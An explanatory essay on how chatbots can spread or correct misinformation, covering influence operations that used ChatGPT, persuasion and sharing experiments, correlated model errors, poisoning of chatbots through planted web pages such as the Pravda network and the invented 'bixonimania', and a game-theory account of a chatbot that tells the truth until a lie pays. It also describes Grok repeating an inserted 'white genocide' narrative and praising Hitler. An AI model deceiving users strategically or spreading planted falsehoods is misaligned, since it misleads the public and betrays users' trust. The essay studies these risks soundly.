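Governments and companies that run covert influence campaigns also have to get people to see their messages. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on campaigns it catches using ChatGPT and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), a campaign rated 1 stays within a single community or platform, while one rated 6 triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five campaigns OpenAI described in May 2024 scored above 2.

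Most later campaigns also seem to have reached few people. In June 2026, OpenAI found no evidence that a campaign from China about American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. In August, OpenAI described a Russian campaign that had built a website of copied academic work but apparently reached relatively small audiences.

Two campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 did better. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports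 that OpenAI rated the campaign 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

One episode shows how a false claim could affect a population indirectly. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), operators of an influence campaign said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

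The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to write both articles and social media comments, and it reached far more readers when an established outlet carried its work. It published nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though far fewer people may have read the articles. The comments got few likes, views or replies. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

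These ratings measure how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it. A politician, for example, may comment on a false story only to deny it. The operators' own reports are also unreliable, because they asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for even if they hadn't been involved. On the other hand, OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it detects, and it can't see those that use other companies' models or models downloaded to the operators' own computers.

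These audiences also did not talk to a chatbot. The operators used ChatGPT as a writing tool, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the Russian campaign's work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators write well enough to be published by legitimate outlets, which would have been a struggle for them a few years ago. If he is right, AI did more to help them reach readers than to improve their arguments.

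### Are the fears overblown?

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. It addressed the worry that AI would make false content more plentiful, better written and more personal. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute gives some of the paper's reasons. Polished writing may make a false message seem less authentic, and AI does little to improve the systems that deliver messages to chosen users. Tailored messages also have little effect on most people, who don't pay attention to them in the first place.

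Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the question after the 2024 elections. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, they conclude that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of persuading large numbers of people.

Later research supports some of this. Personalising arguments barely made them more persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the Iranian comments drew little attention. But the argument about inattention applies best to messages that people didn't ask for. Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants to know the answer, so they pay attention to it.

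The evidence from the 2024 elections is also dated. AFP describes the November 2026 vote as the first American federal election in which millions of people actively relied on AI tools for political information. Simon and Altay may still be right about that election, but they couldn't have shown it in 2025.

Some researchers expect larger effects because the models have become so persuasive and so many people depend on them. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that someone who gained control of widely used AI systems could quickly run mass persuasion campaigns, aim them at particular groups and, in extreme cases, influence elections. All three also worked on the 2025 paper, which concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing human methods. Their new experiments show that acceptance has increased. They did not measure exposure, which would also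 have to increase greatly for such a campaign to influence an election. The hostile takeover would also have to succeed and go unnoticed for long enough to matter.

The two sides therefore disagree less about how much a chatbot can persuade someone in a conversation than about how many people will have such conversations, which chatbots they will use, and who will control those chatbots. Simon and Altay can accept every result from the persuasion experiments and still expect chatbots to have little effect on an election, as long as few people ask them about politics and most of the answers are right.

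Election results and polls are not precise enough to settle this. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the highest figure in the illustration, 400,000 people, is only 0.4% of adults. That no effect was visible in 2024 is good evidence against a huge one, but hundreds of thousands of people could have changed their minds without a visible change in the polls.

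## Do false beliefs from chatbots spread and add up, or cancel out?

People misled by a chatbot may repeat its false claims to others, which would raise the total number misled. In an experiment on sharing, chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories changed what people were willing to post far more than chatbots that argued for them. People may also be misled in opposite directions, which would leave average opinion roughly where it was. But different chatbots often make the same mistakes, so these errors can add up rather than cancel out.

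### What people would post

In their fourth conspiracy experiment, with 1,272 participants, Costello and colleagues also measured willingness to share. Each participant wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share each one publicly. Five language models scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), without information about which side the chatbot had argued, and the researchers used the median score. One researcher also scored 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models 87% of the time about which side a post took.

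A post counted as public support for the theory if both its score and the participant's likelihood of sharing it were above 50. When the chatbot argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When the chatbot argued for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant, although those with Claude and Grok came close. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, the share who would post in support fell by 20.8 points.

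Private beliefs had moved about equally in both directions with Claude, Grok and Gemini, so the difference in sharing needs another explanation. The same pattern appeared with a finer measure, which multiplied each post's stance by the likelihood of sharing it. That measure can detect changes that the cut-off at 50 could hide, since the cut-off counts a supportive post once however strident it becomes.

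Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Someone who privately comes to think a theory is probably true might still not want to be seen promoting it, whereas posting a correction carries little risk. The gap in sharing was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the chatbot's side, which fits this explanation. But the experiment didn't vary the risk to people's reputations, so it didn't test the explanation directly.

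The posts were also imaginary, although earlier research cited in the paper found that stated intentions to share do predict real sharing. Other features of the experiment could have made people unusually cautious. For example, the consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. There was also no control group, so if people become warier the second time someone asks them to post, the results would understate the effect of arguments for a theory and overstate the effect of arguments against it.

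People can also pass on a claim without posting it. *Information from social ties predicts conspiracy beliefs* describes a survey of Americans four to eight days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024. Among those who had heard a rumour that Democratic operatives planned the shooting, 53% had seen it on social media and 32% had heard it through people they knew. As the paper's title indicates, hearing things from people you know is linked to believing them. Someone who wouldn't post a theory might still mention it to a friend, because the risk to their reputation is smaller.

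How much sharing adds to the total depends on how many others each believer convinces. Suppose chatbots mislead 50,000 people, and each believer convinces *r* others on average, who then do the same:

total believers = 50,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 50,000 / (1 − *r*), if *r* is below 1

The total is about 56,000 if *r* is 0.1, 100,000 if it is 0.5, and 500,000 if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or above, the claim keeps spreading until no new people are left to convince. For every 100 people who heard Claude or Grok argue for a theory, about nine more posted in support of it than otherwise would have. If all 100 had become believers, each of those nine would have to convince about 11 readers for *r* to reach 1 through posts alone.

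### When errors cancel out

Suppose chatbots mislead 1,000 people about how common burglary is, and each person is equally likely to end up with a figure that is too high or too low. The group with high figures and the group with low figures will rarely be the same size, just as 1,000 coin tosses rarely give exactly 500 heads. The typical difference between them is about 32 people, the square root of 1,000. If chatbots mislead everyone in the same direction, the difference is 1,000.

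| Direction of the errors | Net shift among 1,000 people | Net shift among 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Either direction equally likely | about 32 | about 1,000 |
| 55% one way, 45% the other | about 100 | about 100,000 |
| All one way | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Random errors matter less as the number of people grows. They typically produce a net shift of 3.2% among 1,000 people but only 0.1% among a million. If the errors lean 55% to 45% in one direction, the net shift is 10% in groups of either size. A slight lean that would be hard to distinguish from chance in a small study can therefore shift a large population much more than random errors do.

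Even if opposite errors cancel out in the average, all 1,000 people are still wrong about burglary. Some may buy an expensive alarm they don't need, and others may leave their doors unlocked. Many errors, such as wrong birthdays, don't have opposite directions, so they can't cancel out. But if a chatbot gives ten users ten different wrong birthdays for the same person, no single false belief becomes common.

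Sycophancy can polarize a population without changing its average opinion. If half of a country leans each way on a question, and a flattering chatbot moves everyone five points further towards the view they already hold, the average stays the same but the gap between the two sides grows by ten points.

### Do different chatbots make the same mistakes?

Errors cancel out only if they are largely independent. A popular chatbot can give millions of people the same wrong answer, but competing chatbots could offset its mistakes if they made different ones.

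*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different language models are by comparing hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

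Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they still make.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people also choose tempting wrong options and answer keys can be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI and Anthropic models also share confident errors, but its sample was tiny, with one comparison based on only 12 questions that both models got wrong. On one question, every model chose the same answer but the key listed another, so the key may have been wrong.

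Multiple-choice tests also give every model the same few wrong answers to choose from. When models write their own answers, the overlap in their errors varies. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined made-up names in code written in the Rust programming language. Of the invented modules (named sections of code), 55% appeared in more than one model's output, compared with only 25% of the other invented items. In *HalluScore* (2026), many models hallucinated on the same difficult questions. Two DeepSeek models overlapped by 65.8%, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%.

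That result is compatible with the finding that better models share more errors, because the two studies measure different things. *HalluScore* counts how often two models fail on the same question, which happens less when one of them rarely fails. Kim and colleagues look only at questions both models get wrong and count how often the wrong answers match.

Chatbots' forecasts also tend to be wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 study, which can't have used the same questions. The choice of questions matters because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the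 same direction. The true difference between chatbots and people may therefore be smaller.

Shared errors make a second chatbot less useful for checking the first. Suppose two chatbots each get 100 out of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors were independent, they would on average both be wrong on 10 questions and give the same wrong answer to 3.3 of them. If they were both wrong on 50 questions and agreed on 60% of those, they would give the same wrong answer to 30. A user who compared their answers would still see them disagree on 70 of each chatbot's 100 errors, but would see a wrong answer confirmed nine times as often as with independent errors.

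The direction of chatbots' errors can depend on the language someone uses, so people who use different languages can get different falsehoods from the same products. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China social media users and found that Mandarin speakers were far more likely to be exposed to them than English speakers. Every claim in the test favoured China, so the results can't show which way chatbots' errors lean overall.

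A model's origin also doesn't always predict which way it leans. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four models built from one base model and adapted for different language communities. The questions, in Ukrainian, Russian and English, covered ten contested narratives about Russia's war against Ukraine. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Models built from the same base model can therefore make different errors.

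### From websites to chatbots and back into print

A false claim can reach several chatbots at once if they all draw on the same web pages. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tested this by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts and uploaded two papers to a server for studies that have not been peer reviewed. In the papers, the team thanked colleagues at the "Starship Enterprise", and in at least one they stated outright that the paper was made up.

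By April 2024, Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention bixonimania. Some scientists then cited the fake papers in their own work, which suggests that they hadn't read them.

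A false claim could loop from chatbots to published papers and back this way, because a published citation gives chatbots another apparently reliable source. But the case doesn't prove that the whole loop occurred. The scientists may have found the papers through an ordinary search rather than a chatbot, and nobody has shown that their citations made later chatbot answers worse. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a version without people, in which an AI reports news that other AI systems then take in and spread. The paper describes this as a risk but doesn't measure it.

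Governments and their contractors have tried to influence chatbots on a much larger scale. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a pro-Russian group of websites called the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to reach human readers. A 2025 audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. The advertising firm that created it received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. This is evidence that someone tried to steer chatbots' answers, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked.

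NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives spread by foreign states. AI summaries in search results did so less often, though still in most cases. This doesn't show that chatbots have improved since the 2025 audit, because a chatbot that repeats a third of false narratives also resists most of them.

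Developers can remove some of this material. TildeOpen's team excluded the Pravda network's websites from its training data, and Google changed its spam rules after the BBC journalist's hot-dog experiment. But blocking known sites doesn't stop new ones. 24 Kanal's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, a Ukrainian news report, says researchers could still plant other invented facts after Google's change. Readers may also not notice how weak the evidence is. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* cites a study in which people were less likely to click on source links when an AI summary appeared.

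### Correcting a false story while it is new

Other sources can stop a false belief from building up if they correct it quickly enough. This is hardest with breaking news, because rumours spread before much is known. In the survey after the Trump shooting, 53% of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 41% had heard the claim that Democratic operatives were behind it. Nearly a third of those who had heard the second claim thought it was likely true.

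*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called DebunkBot in two experiments, one in the days after that shooting and the other about a week after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments included 1,514 American adults who held conspiracy beliefs about the shooting or the assassination. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to talk with DebunkBot, which argued against their theory. Most of the others either read a 15-item fact sheet or talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

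DebunkBot lowered belief in participants' own theories by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after Kirk's death, compared with the conversation about pets. The fact sheet lowered it by only about one point each time. DebunkBot's effect is useful but modest, since conspiracy belief about these events averaged around 64 out of 100.

The models' training data ended before both events, so the researchers gave them a list of confirmed facts, debunked rumours and open questions based on news reports. Little was known about the man who shot Trump. In those conversations, DebunkBot relied less on facts than in earlier experiments on well-known conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. A correction may therefore work even before there is much evidence against a rumour, although the experiments didn't test which of these tactics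 persuaded people.

DebunkBot also made a serious mistake in 34 conversations. It said that Kirk had not been murdered, even though its instructions contained the facts and allowed it to search the web, probably because its training data came from before his death. An outdated model that wasn't given those facts could give all its users the same false answer, and those errors wouldn't cancel out.

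It is unclear whether one correction protects people against the next rumour. Two months after the first shooting, police arrested another man suspected of planning to kill Trump. Participants who had talked to DebunkBot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden from most people. But in the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, participants who had talked to DebunkBot were no less likely than others to hold conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church. Their belief in common conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

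Corrections also have to reach people who may not want them. In the first experiment, 32 people quit during or after the conversation with DebunkBot, compared with three in the group that talked about pets. Outside an experiment, believers would have to start the conversation themselves, which New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes as the main challenge. Bots can also correct claims where they appear. David Rand, one of the researchers, told The Wall Street Journal that the team had built bots that check posts on the social network Bluesky when someone tags them. The replies are public, so people reading the comments can see the correction without choosing to talk to a chatbot.

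### Which false claims would accumulate?

No study has followed a false claim from a chatbot through a whole population, so any answer has to combine evidence about sharing, shared errors and correction.

Belief in conspiracy theories about famous events seems relatively unlikely to build up through ordinary chatbot use. Leading chatbots usually reject the best-known theories, many other sources correct them, and people hesitate to promote them in public. That could change if a company or government instructed a widely used chatbot to argue for one, because every user would then hear the same case.

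Duller false claims are more likely to build up. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for an uncommon medicine or describes an outdated benefit rule as current, repeating the answer doesn't seem embarrassing. Concern for reputation, which may keep people from posting conspiracy theories, would therefore do little to stop them from sharing it. Other chatbots may give the same answer if they learned from the same outdated or planted pages.

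Obscure subjects also get fewer corrections. Bixonimania, a made-up eye condition, could enter chatbots' answers partly because no doctor had a reason to write that it didn't exist. A false story about a presidential candidate attracts fact-checkers as it spreads, but a false claim about a rare eye condition may mislead a few people every week for years without anyone noticing.

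## How far does a reputation for dishonesty limit a chatbot's influence?

A reputation for dishonesty should stop a chatbot from persuading people, however fluent its claims, but only if they know about the lying, remember that a claim came from that chatbot, and can stop using it. Any of these conditions can fail in everyday life. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that distrust keeps some people away from chatbots, but Americans overall now use chatbots more while trusting AI less.

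### Why a known liar shouldn't persuade anyone

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence. When a source makes a claim, the evidence is the fact that the source made it:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of making the claim if it is true ÷ chance of making it if it is false)

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A careful source would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from that source multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the listener's belief from 50% to 90%. An indiscriminate source would make the claim 90% of the time either way, perhaps because someone is paying for the claim. Hearing it from that source doesn't change the odds, so the listener's belief should stay at 50%.

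Listeners seldom know which kind of source they are dealing with. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that it is the indiscriminate kind. If the claim is true, both kinds make it 90% of the time. If it is false, the indiscriminate kind still makes it 90% of the time and the other kind 10%, so the chance of hearing it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. Listeners are therefore about 3.5 times as likely to hear the claim if it is true (90% / 26%), so hearing it raises their belief from 50% to 78%.

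| Suspicion that the source is indiscriminate | Belief after one claim | Highest belief after any number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 78% | 83% |
| 50% | 64% | 67% |
| 80% | 55% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is for a source that makes many separate claims for one conclusion, none of which the listener can check. A careful source would rarely produce a long list of claims for a false conclusion, but an indiscriminate source would produce one for any conclusion. However long the list, a listener with suspicion *s* can therefore reach a belief of at most 1/(1 + *s*).

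In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots that made more claims were more persuasive, but most of the effect seemed to come from the first dozen claims. A limit of this kind would produce that pattern, but so would participants getting bored.

The rule covers claims that people accept on the speaker's word. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes these from claims that people accept because they can see that they are sound. A notorious liar can still convince someone that a sourdough starter that doubles every day was half its size the day before, because the listener can check the reasoning. But the listener has only the chatbot's word for an invented laboratory result. Much of the persuasion in the experiments came from factual claims, so distrust ought to weaken a chatbot's most effective way of persuading people.

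### Telling the truth until a lie pays

A dishonest source can avoid this limit by being honest at first. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. A promise to be honest proves nothing, so people become credible only by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, they then benefit from using that credibility to lie.

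Suppose a dishonest source would gain 1 from a lie in any of its first nine conversations with a user and 50 from a lie in the tenth, and that the user leaves after catching a lie. The source gains 1 if it lies straight away, but 50 if it tells the truth nine times and then lies. A patient liar therefore gives the same first nine answers as an honest source, and the user can't use those answers to tell them apart.

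A record of true answers still makes a patient liar more credible, because less patient liars are exposed early. Suppose a user starts with a 20% suspicion that the source is a liar, and half of all liars lie in the first nine conversations. Nine true answers then reduce the suspicion to about 11%. By the rule above, a lie in the tenth conversation would raise the user's belief in the false claim from 50% to 83%, compared with 78% if the source had no record.

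Nearly all the students in the study by Jones and colleagues accepted a false claim from a chatbot that had been right four times. However, a chatbot's record mattered only when students saw the right answers, and users of real chatbots often don't see them.

Sobel's theory also gives a reason to trust some chatbots more than others. A company that hopes to keep its customers for years has a lot to lose if they catch its chatbot lying. A campaign that sets up a chatbot for one election has little to lose once voting is close, and it can launch its next chatbot under a new name. The theory doesn't cover hallucinations, because it is about liars who choose when to lie, and hallucinations are unintentional.

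A reputation for dishonesty also depends on users finding out about each other's experiences. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) analyses a patient player who faces a series of short-term opponents and announces an intended action each time. The player can build a reputation because each new opponent knows whether the player kept its word in the past. Chatbot conversations are private, so a person who receives a false answer usually can't warn the next user, and may not know that the answer was false.

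A chatbot's lies may also come from someone other than the company whose reputation they damage. In May 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. The Decoder reports that the employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and that Grok repeated these views in public. The company had a reason to protect its reputation, but that didn't stop one employee from putting it at risk. Chen, Kalla and Le fear that someone could take over a widely used chatbot, and that person would have even less reason to protect its reputation.

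### A chatbot that lies about one subject

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, which they call epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still watch a little where everyone is going, and pay closer attention when someone moves erratically. Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers, also worked on *Misinformation reloaded*.

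In their account, a reliable source must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that it knows the truth and wants to share it. Both qualities can vary with the subject, the audience and the circumstances. For example, someone may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Ideally, people would judge a source separately on each subject, but this takes effort, so they often rely on a general impression instead.

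People can form general impressions from very little evidence. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people judged a face's trustworthiness after seeing it for a tenth of a second much as they did with unlimited time. People are also bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when they are trained to do it or the speaker is a three-year-old child. A chatbot's written answers give readers no face or behaviour to judge.

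This makes a mostly accurate chatbot that lies about one subject especially hard to catch. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions for a user and lies in the ten about a particular company. If the user checks 50 answers at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is a lie. The user will probably conclude that the chatbot is excellent, which is a fair description overall, since 99% of its answers are correct.

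Checking more answers on other subjects wouldn't help. A chatbot that lies only about that company would answer the other 990 questions the same way as one that never lies, so by Bayes' rule those answers should not change the user's suspicion about the company. A user who relies on a general impression will instead trust the chatbot on the one subject it lies about.

To some extent, people check answers on some subjects more than others. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries, many respondents said they verified AI search answers, especially about health or politics. This helps when the lie is about a subject people already consider risky. They have less reason to check an answer about which dishwasher brand is most reliable, though a company might pay to change it.

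The May 2025 change to Grok affected one subject, but people noticed it quickly because Grok brought up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. If the change had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, those answers would have been much harder to tell from ordinary ones.

### Losing track of the source

Even someone who knows that a chatbot lies has to connect that knowledge to a particular claim and remember the connection. Sperber and colleagues discuss experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert in which people read statements about invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then received a signal that each was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true.

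Gilbert concluded that people accept what they hear automatically and reject it only with further effort. Sperber and colleagues doubt this, because people had no reason to care whether his test statements, such as those about what a "Monishna" was, were true. When later researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. A warning may therefore be most likely to fail when the claim is dull and the reader is busy, as is often the case when people ask chatbots questions.

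Even when people heed a warning about a source, its message can become more persuasive over time as they forget why they discounted it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. In a classic experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students the same articles, attributed to a trustworthy source for some and an untrustworthy one for others. An article on nuclear submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen.

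The sleeper effect doesn't always appear. In a 2004 review of the research, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it depended on both the message and the reason for doubting it making a strong impression at first. The effect was also stronger when people learned the reason after reading the message. This could happen when someone reads a persuasive chatbot answer and finds out a week later that the chatbot was lying. Readers who already know can discount each claim as they read it, so the claims have less initial influence that could return later.

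It isn't known whether the effect occurs with chatbots. The long follow-ups by Lin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion faded, but neither compared a chatbot that people had reason to think dishonest with one they trusted. The chemtrails experiments don't answer the question either, because a second chatbot rebutted the false claims immediately.

People can also pass on a chatbot's claim without naming the chatbot. If a friend says that a certain supplement damages the liver and doesn't mention that a chatbot said so, the listener judges the claim by the friend's reputation. Suppose the listener would give the chatbot no weight but considers the friend careful enough that their belief in the claim rises from 50% to 90%. It should not have moved. If three such friends separately repeat the same chatbot answer, and the listener treats them as independent, the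 listener's odds that the claim is true rise from even to 729 to 1.

Listeners who know that their friends repeat chatbot claims can protect themselves only by trusting those friends less. If they think half of what a friend passes on comes from an indiscriminate chatbot, hearing a claim from that friend raises their belief in it to only 64%, even when the friend has seen the evidence in person.

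Covert campaigns deliberately hide the chatbot's role. The Iranian operators OpenAI caught using ChatGPT published their articles under the names of invented journalists, so readers who distrusted ChatGPT had no way to know they were reading its work. Some people don't recognise AI text even when it isn't hidden. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 19% of respondents didn't know whether they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week.

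### Do people stop using chatbots they distrust?

In the United States, use and distrust have risen together. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in summer 2024. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently, but the increase is too big to be explained by the wording. The share using ChatGPT grew from 34% to 44% in the last year of that period.

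The share of Americans who say they don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, according to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) from the polling company Morning Consult. Another 27% trusted it only a little.

Distrust probably does keep many people from hearing a chatbot's false claims. Among the people in the Pew survey who didn't use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason and 30% as a minor one. Those who called it a major reason make up about 23% of all American adults. Some of them would stay away even if chatbots were perfectly accurate, since people could choose more than one reason and 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major one.

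People who use chatbots for news trust them more than average. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 20% of people across its international survey trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among people who used chatbots for news and 17% among those who didn't. Only 10% of people used chatbots for news in a given week, so the overall figure mostly reflects the views of non-users. A poll showing low trust in chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how sceptical their users are.

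| Survey | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, six countries, 2025 | 29% trust ChatGPT | 22% used ChatGPT in the past week |
| Reuters Institute, international, 2026 | 20% trust news from chatbots | 10% get news from chatbots weekly |
| Laughlin, United States, spring 2026 | 37% trust AI "a lot" or "some" | 49% use chatbots |

The questions differ too much to compare rows. Trust also varies greatly by country. Laughlin subtracts the share of people who distrust ChatGPT from the share who trust it, and gets 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. A bad reputation may therefore limit a chatbot's influence in Canada but have very little effect in Nigeria. Trust in ChatGPT rose over the past year in most of the countries with figures for both years.

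People can reasonably use a chatbot they distrust, because it can save time on tasks whose results they can check, such as writing a spreadsheet formula. They also seem confident that they can handle the risk. When Morning Consult asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, they gave themselves a net score of +16 and AI companies −14.

Doubts about chatbots' accuracy may not stop people from using them for news. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that, in an August 2025 survey, about half of those who got news from chatbots, even rarely, said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. Of the same group, 24% found it easy to tell what was true, 33% found it difficult and 42% weren't sure.

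Other people encounter AI answers without choosing to. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 54% had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week, compared with 34% who had used any AI tool such as ChatGPT. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 46% of Americans who had seen these summaries had little or no trust in them, and 6% trusted them a lot. Someone who distrusts the summaries can scroll past them, but because they are at the top of the page, that person has to do so on every search.

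Distrust doesn't reliably make people check, either. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The gap may arise because clicking builds trust when the source confirms the answer, or because distrustful people ignore both the answer and its links. Distrustful people who ignore the answer avoid its errors, but those who read it without checking the sources have only their distrust to protect them.

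The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that trust and use go together more closely for chatbots than for social media. Its explanation is that people choose to get news from a chatbot but come across it on social media while doing other things. If so, the link should weaken as companies build chatbots into search engines, phones and office software, and a bad reputation will protect fewer people.

### What happened after Grok praised Hitler

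Publicised failures are a rough test of the theory, because many people learn at the same time that a chatbot is unreliable. Among the most conspicuous were Grok's in early July 2025, when it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect". PolitiFact quotes a reply in which Grok named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "vile anti-white hate". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

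Grok then became more popular. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* reports that daily downloads of Grok's iPhone app rose from 52,000 to 197,000 in mid-July. Ariel's *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* reports that estimated revenue from Grok's mobile apps grew from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August.

These figures don't show that the scandal helped, because xAI released a much better model, Grok 4, on 9 July. It added animated companions a few days later, and Musk promoted the new features heavily. The venture capital firm a16z links a rise of nearly 40% in Grok's mobile use that July to these launches. Growth might have been even faster without the antisemitic posts. But the figures do show that a notorious failure was not enough to drive users away while the product was improving.

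Between April 2025 and April 2026, xAI's net trust among Americans fell by 5.5 points, the most of any leading AI brand that Morning Consult tracks. Grok's failures may explain little of that decline, because Perplexity fell by 5.4 points and Meta AI by 5.0, though neither had called itself MechaHitler, as Grok had. Average trust in ten leading AI brands, including xAI, rose until October 2025, through the months when Grok was making headlines.

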